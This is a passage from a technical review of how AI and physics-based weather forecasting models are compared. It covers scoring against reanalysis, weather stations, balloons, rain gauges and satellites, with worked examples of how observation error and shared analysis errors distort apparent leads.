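*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* reaches broadly the same conclusions with ERA5 and with operational analyses as the reference. It first converts each forecast into a probability distribution, based on the reference values that accompanied higher and lower forecasts at the same grid point, assuming only that a higher forecast should never imply lower temperatures. It then applies a version of the CRPS that includes only the part of the distribution beyond the threshold. This penalises both missed extremes and false alarms.

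The conversion explains much of the stability. If HRES is always 1.5 °C warmer than ERA5 in some valley, the fitted distribution lies 1.5 °C lower than the forecast, and the offset no longer affects the score. The conversion also makes single runs and mean forecasts comparable, because both become probability distributions. The score then depends on how well each forecast distinguishes hotter days from cooler ones. By that measure, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings in 2020, from moderate extremes to records.

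The conversion uses the same year of data on which the forecasts are scored, so it measures how much useful information a forecast contains. A forecasting centre would have to estimate the correction from earlier years and might not achieve the same accuracy. The ranking is also uncertain, because the forecasters were closer together when Biegert and colleagues applied the method to 2022, with HRES-fc0 as the reference. HRES no longer had a consistent lead on records. Aurora and GraphCast beat it on cold records at medium and long lead times, and Pangu-Weather was generally the least informative.

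## Scoring against instruments

Forecasters trained on ERA5 or HRES-fc0 score better against the dataset they were trained on, so many researchers use thermometers, rain gauges and weather balloons to decide between the two. An instrument reading doesn't depend on a forecasting model, but it describes a single point, and comparing it with a gridded forecast introduces new errors.

### From a grid to a thermometer

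A weather station is rarely exactly at a grid point, so the researcher must first estimate the forecast's value at the station. ECMWF uses the value at the nearest grid point (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*). In the Norwegian wind study, Chen and colleagues used bilinear interpolation, which averages the four surrounding grid points and gives the nearer ones more weight. Suppose the forecast is 10 °C at the southwestern point, 12 °C at the southeastern, 11 °C at the northwestern and 13 °C at the northeastern. For a station 30% of the way from west to east and 20% of the way from south to north, bilinear interpolation gives 10.8 °C, while the nearest grid point gives 10 °C.

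The next step corrects for height. ECMWF lowers the forecast by 6.5 °C for every kilometre that the station stands above the model's terrain, or 2.6 °C for a station 400 metres higher. ERA5's analysis of 2-metre temperature assumes a smaller rate, 4.5 °C per kilometre, which gives 1.8 °C. The choice of rate changes the forecast at this station by 0.8 °C, easily as much as the difference between two good forecasters. On calm winter nights, cold air can collect in valleys and leave the slopes warmer, in which case both corrections go in the wrong direction.

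Researchers also have to discard faulty readings. ERA5 rejects a temperature reading that differs from its background by more than 7.5 °C. A limit that strict would be risky in scoring because it could remove a forecast's largest errors. Measuring the limit from one forecaster's values also gives that forecaster an advantage over the others.

Weather balloons report measurements at standard pressure levels, but many models calculate the weather at other heights, so the researcher also has to interpolate vertically between the model's levels.

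### How observation error compresses a lead

Representativeness error is the mismatch between the value at a point and the average over its grid box. Together with the instrument's own error, it makes up the observation error.

Suppose two forecasters have true RMSEs of 1.0 and 0.8 °C, so the second has a 20% lower error. If the observation error is 1.0 °C and independent of the forecasts' errors, the measured RMSEs are

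√(1.0² + 1.0²) = 1.41 °C

√(0.8² + 1.0²) = 1.28 °C

The measured lead is only 9%. The table shows how it changes with the observation error and with the size of the forecast errors.

| Observation error | Measured lead, true RMSEs 1.0 and 0.8 °C | Measured lead, true RMSEs 3.0 and 2.4 °C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 °C | 16% | 19% |
| 1.0 °C | 9% | 18% |
| 2.0 °C | 4% | 13% |

The compression is strongest at short lead times, when forecast errors are small. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) shows this for ECMWF's temperature forecasts by scoring them at the same stations against the instrument readings, the analysis and the step-zero forecast. The mismatch between station and grid accounts for most of the error measured against the readings at first, until the forecast's own errors outgrow it at longer lead times.

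Independent observation error can shrink a real lead but cannot remove or reverse it. In an earlier example, two equally accurate forecasters appeared 14% apart because one shared more of the reanalysis's errors (the covariance term). Against stations with an independent error of 1.0 °C, both would have an RMSE of 1.41 °C and that false lead would vanish, while a real lead of 14% would shrink to about 7%. FourCastNet's lead over the IFS almost disappeared in the MADIS2020 study, a larger drop than noise of this size would explain. For heat records, Wessel and colleagues found a lead less than half as large against stations as against HRES-fc0, which could reflect either observation error or the loss of a false lead.

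The difference in mean square error is more informative than the percentage, because independent observation error doesn't change it. In the first example, the difference is 1.00 − 0.64 = 0.36 without observation error and 2.00 − 1.64 = 0.36 with it. If the better forecaster leads by the same difference against stations as against an analysis, observation error explains the smaller percentage against stations. If the difference is smaller against stations, the better forecaster probably shared errors with the analysis, or the comparison with stations added errors that affect that forecaster more than its rival.

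By the same arithmetic, forecasts that nearly tie at stations may differ more in skill than their scores suggest. In the Norwegian study, GraphCast's RMSE for wind was 2.94 metres per second and HRES's was 2.89, a difference of 2%. ERA5's RMSE at these stations was 2.71, which is a rough upper limit for the observation error if all three products have the same mismatch with the stations. Subtracting its square from each forecast's squared RMSE leaves an RMSE of 1.14 for GraphCast and 1.00 for HRES. HRES's lead in predicting wind at the scale of the grid could therefore be between 2% and about 12%.

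### AICON on balloons and on its own analysis

*AICON*, by Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, compares DWD's learned model AICON with the physics-based ICON. Above the ground, AICON led by at least 20% when both models were scored against their shared analysis, but by about 10% when they were scored against observations. The comparison with the analysis used values at the observation sites, so the uneven distribution of balloon stations cannot explain the difference.

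Observation noise alone could explain a drop in AICON's lead from 20% to 10% if the observation error were about 95% as large as ICON's forecast error. But AICON scored worse than ICON against observations at some heights and in some regions. Independent noise cannot reverse which model scores better, so something else must have affected AICON more than ICON in those places.

AICON's smaller lead over ICON against balloons could come from interpolation between AICON's 13 levels, which Göcke and colleagues blame, or from errors that AICON shares with the analysis. If AICON's true RMSE is 0.8 °C and ICON's is 1.0 °C, an independent interpolation error of 0.6 °C in AICON alone would make their scores equal. Both effects would be strongest at short lead times, so the shape of the error curve can't distinguish them. DWD could separate them by reducing ICON's forecasts to the same 13 levels and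 comparing both models with balloons again. If AICON's lead then returned to 20%, interpolation would be the cause.

The surface scores barely changed between the two references, even though representativeness error is usually large near the ground. This is consistent with the calculation, because compression has little visible effect where two models' scores are already close.

A longer evaluation covers forecasts started at 00 UTC from March 2025 to February 2026, out to 7.5 days. Scored against weather stations, AICON was better than ICON for most surface variables in the first few days, especially in summer. It was worse for surface pressure beyond about day 2 and for geopotential, most clearly in winter. AICON was also weak on geopotential when scored against the analysis, so that weakness does not depend on the reference. Scored against rain gauges in the summer of 2025, the two models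 were about equal overall, but AICON predicted 24-hour totals better on the first two days, for both light and heavy rain.

RMSE rewards smooth forecasts even when they are scored against instruments. Göcke and colleagues also tested a coarser AICON with a 52-kilometre grid, trained to minimise its error over 24 hours. In June 2025, it had a lower RMSE than ICON when compared with balloon measurements for most upper-air variables in the Northern Hemisphere and the tropics, but it lost detail at scales below about 1,000 kilometres. To keep that detail, DWD chose a 13-kilometre version without this training for daily use.

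### Seven learned models in India

Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, compared seven machine-learning weather models with 2022 readings from 458 India Meteorological Department stations. The models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora, AIFS, GenCast and two versions of FourCastNet. The study calculated the mean absolute error (the average size of the error, ignoring sign) for temperature and wind near the ground. All the models except Aurora were closest to ERA5, which they were trained on. Aurora, which was trained on sixteen data sets, was closest to HRES. Errors against the stations were 15–45% larger than errors against ERA5.

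Gupta and colleagues conclude that benchmarks based on reanalysis can overstate forecast skill. The learned models' errors are 15–45% larger against stations than against reanalysis, but this is weaker evidence of a false advantage than it seems. A physics-based forecast would also have a larger error against stations than against its own analysis. If errors are bell-shaped, an independent observation error between 0.57 and 1.05 times the forecast error would produce the whole 15–45% range.

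However, observation noise does not explain how the gap between the two scores changes with lead time. A fixed observation error of 1.0 °C raises an RMSE of 1.0 °C by 41% but an RMSE of 3.0 °C by only 5%, so the scores against stations and ERA5 should converge as forecasts get longer. Gupta and colleagues found that they diverged, and at 15 days the errors against stations were about twice those against ERA5. This is possibly because temperature and wind vary more at a point than on average over a grid box, so the mismatch grows when the weather is unusual. The models may also drift towards ERA5's average conditions, including its local biases, but a constant bias would not explain a widening gap.

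### ECMWF's scores for AIFS

ECMWF trains AIFS on ERA5 but starts its forecasts from the same operational analysis as the IFS, so neither model has an advantage in initial conditions. In Haiden's comparison of the two ensembles, the AIFS ensemble's CRPS was up to 15% lower than the IFS ensemble's for 2-metre temperature scored against station observations, and up to 10% lower for 850 hPa temperature scored against the analysis.

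AIFS's lead was at least as large against instruments as against the analysis, although compression should have made it smaller. If observation error makes up a quarter of the IFS's mean square error, a 15% lead in RMSE at stations corresponds to a true lead of about 21%. The CRPS would not follow this formula exactly, but noise reduces a percentage lead on that measure too. The two scores are for different variables, so they don't show how changing the reference would affect the lead for a single variable.

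At short lead times, AIFS was better than the IFS for 2-metre temperature but not at 850 hPa. The 2-metre gain must therefore come from conditions near the ground rather than from a better forecast of the large-scale weather. Haiden notes that the training data for AIFS included the IFS's land-surface analysis. A smaller average bias explains only part of the gain. In mountainous areas, AIFS's five-day forecasts were worse than the IFS's.

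Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS's error was typically 5–15% lower than the IFS's over the medium range as a whole. Its precipitation forecasts were about 10% better, equivalent to half a day to a day of lead time. AIFS predicted the positions of tropical cyclones much better than the IFS but tended to make the storms too weak.

The ranking of ECMWF's physics-based wind forecasts in the tropics depends on the reference. At 850 hPa, ECMWF does not have the lowest two-day error when each forecasting centre is scored against its own analysis, but it has the lowest overall error against balloon measurements. Haiden and colleagues explain that a smooth analysis and a smooth forecast can lower the RMSE, and that smoothness helps less when forecasts are scored against observations.

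Scoring against observations instead of an analysis can also improve a learned forecaster's scores. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second version of AIFS had errors up to 30% larger than the first for 2-metre temperature in the Arctic between January and March 2026, when each version was scored against the analysis it started from. The new analysis differed because ECMWF had improved how its model represents snow on sea ice. AIFS had trained on only five months of trial data from the new system and had not fully learned the change. Near the ground, the deterioration was less evident against observations, and the AIFS ensemble generally still beat the IFS for Arctic temperature. But the largest deterioration was over sea ice, where there are few weather stations, so the better result may partly reflect where the instruments are.

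### Stations that already shaped the analysis

Station readings are less independent than they seem, because ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis use many of them. In its 2-metre temperature analysis, ERA5 assumes a typical error of 1.5 °C for the background and 2 °C for a station reading. With a single station, the weight on the reading is

weight = 1.5² / (1.5² + 2²) = 0.36

A learned forecaster trained on ERA5 therefore learns from temperatures already adjusted towards station measurements. In GraphCast's training, 2-metre temperature had as much weight as air temperature on all 37 levels combined. The IFS, by contrast, calculates 2-metre temperature from values at the surface and the model's lowest level. A learned forecaster may do better at stations because ERA5 is more accurate there, and its station scores may then overestimate its accuracy elsewhere.

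This can also create a false advantage. Suppose a thermometer always reads 1 °C too warm and moves ERA5 by 0.36 °C. A forecaster that reproduces ERA5's error has an average error of 0.64 °C against that thermometer, while an unbiased forecaster has an average error of 1 °C.

Readings can also be wrong by much more. In *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*, Christensen, Barker and colleagues describe a recurring case over the Ethiopian Highlands. On about 7% of days between 2014 and 2016, ERA5's temperature at 06 UTC jumped to as much as 5 °C above GraphCast's six-hour forecast, over an area about 1,000 kilometres across. ECMWF's operational analysis had the same jumps, but the short forecasts used to produce it did not. Christensen and colleagues traced the jumps to stations whose readings came from the wrong time of day. In Ethiopia, 06 UTC is nine in the morning, when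 temperatures rise quickly, so readings from a few hours later would be much too warm.

ERA5 usually rejects mistimed station readings, but some pass the 7.5 °C limit. These affect a wide area, because each grid point uses the 50 nearest stations and the region, roughly 700 by 700 kilometres, has only 20 to 30 readings. GraphCast largely learned to ignore the false jumps, with a small loss of accuracy. On mornings with these jumps, a correct forecast would seem several degrees too cold against ERA5, the operational analysis and the mistimed readings, so agreement among the three would not be evidence that they were right.

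### Places without instruments

An average over stations gives most weight to the places with the most stations, which are mainly in Europe, North America and other rich regions. Suppose a physics-based forecast has an RMSE of 1.0 °C everywhere, and a learned forecast has an RMSE of 0.9 °C at 90 stations in a rich region and 1.2 °C at ten stations in a poor region of the same size. The learned forecast's overall RMSE is 7% lower than the physics-based forecast's if all stations count equally, but 6% higher if both regions do.

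Land stations also provide no measurements over most of the ocean, and a balloon network leaves large gaps there. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-impact weather, uses station temperatures for heatwaves and freezes but has to use ERA5 for atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that often form over the sea. Identifying them requires humidity and wind data from the surface up to 200 hPa, an altitude of about 12 kilometres.

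Weather stations can miss even a serious fault in a forecast if it is local. More than about three days ahead, AICON predicts unrealistically heavy rain at isolated coastal grid points, always the same ones. Göcke and colleagues identified these points around the Mediterranean by comparing the forecasts with satellite estimates of rainfall. Rain gauges would reveal the fault only if they stood in the affected grid cells.

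Satellites can fill some of these gaps. Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, compared wave forecasts with satellite altimeters, which measure the height of the sea surface by radar. In the medium range, AIFS's wave height errors were about 10% lower than the IFS's.

### Observations that no analysis has used

A stronger test uses readings that entered neither the training data nor the starting state. One way to get them is to withhold some stations from the assimilation. For a forecaster trained on ERA5, however, ECMWF would have to rerun decades of reanalysis without those stations. Keeping stations out of a forecaster's own training, as Google did for WeatherNext 3, is much easier, but those stations may still have influenced the analyses used to make the forecast. Nearby stations also have similar weather and local climate, so withholding one station in a dense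 network removes little information.

Readings that a forecasting centre has never assimilated are a more practical choice. ECMWF scores its physics-based wave forecasts against ocean buoys that Haiden and colleagues call independent. HealDA uses readings that neither of its two analyses had assimilated, but it compares starting states, not learned forecasters with physics-based ones.

*MAUSAM*, a recent study by Gupta and colleagues, tested the learned forecasters GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast against Indian rain gauges for the monsoon seasons of 2022 and 2024. It reports that ERA5 assimilates no precipitation data from India, although the reanalysis does use satellite readings that contain information about rain. The day-ahead forecasts matched the season's rainfall well over the country as a whole, though they predicted slightly too much.

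The daily amounts were less accurate. The distribution of rainfall in the forecasts closely matched ERA5's, but compared with the gauges in 2024, the models produced too much light rain and too little moderate and heavy rain. Scoring the forecasts against ERA5 would have hidden much of the shortage of heavy rain, because ERA5 has a similar shortage. GraphCast's and AIFS's forecasts also correlated more strongly with ERA5 than with the gauges. GraphCast had the lowest errors in day-ahead forecasts in 2024 but underestimated the most extreme rain in all four regions studied. AIFS came closest to the observed extremes.

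Gupta and colleagues did not include a physics-based forecast in this part of the study, so their result shows that learned forecasters share an error with ERA5, but not whether they are better or worse than physics-based ones. AIFS's 10% lead over the IFS on precipitation is more relevant to that comparison. ECMWF's main precipitation scores use station gauges, and ERA5 does not correct its rainfall with gauge readings, so a lead on those scores is unlikely to come from copying ERA5.

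Even gauges that no analysis has used have errors. Wind and splashing can make them catch too little rain, which Gupta and colleagues think is the most likely reason the forecasts seemed too wet. If the gauges in a region miss 10% of the rain, forecasts that are 10% too low will appear unbiased, and correct forecasts will appear about 11% too wet.
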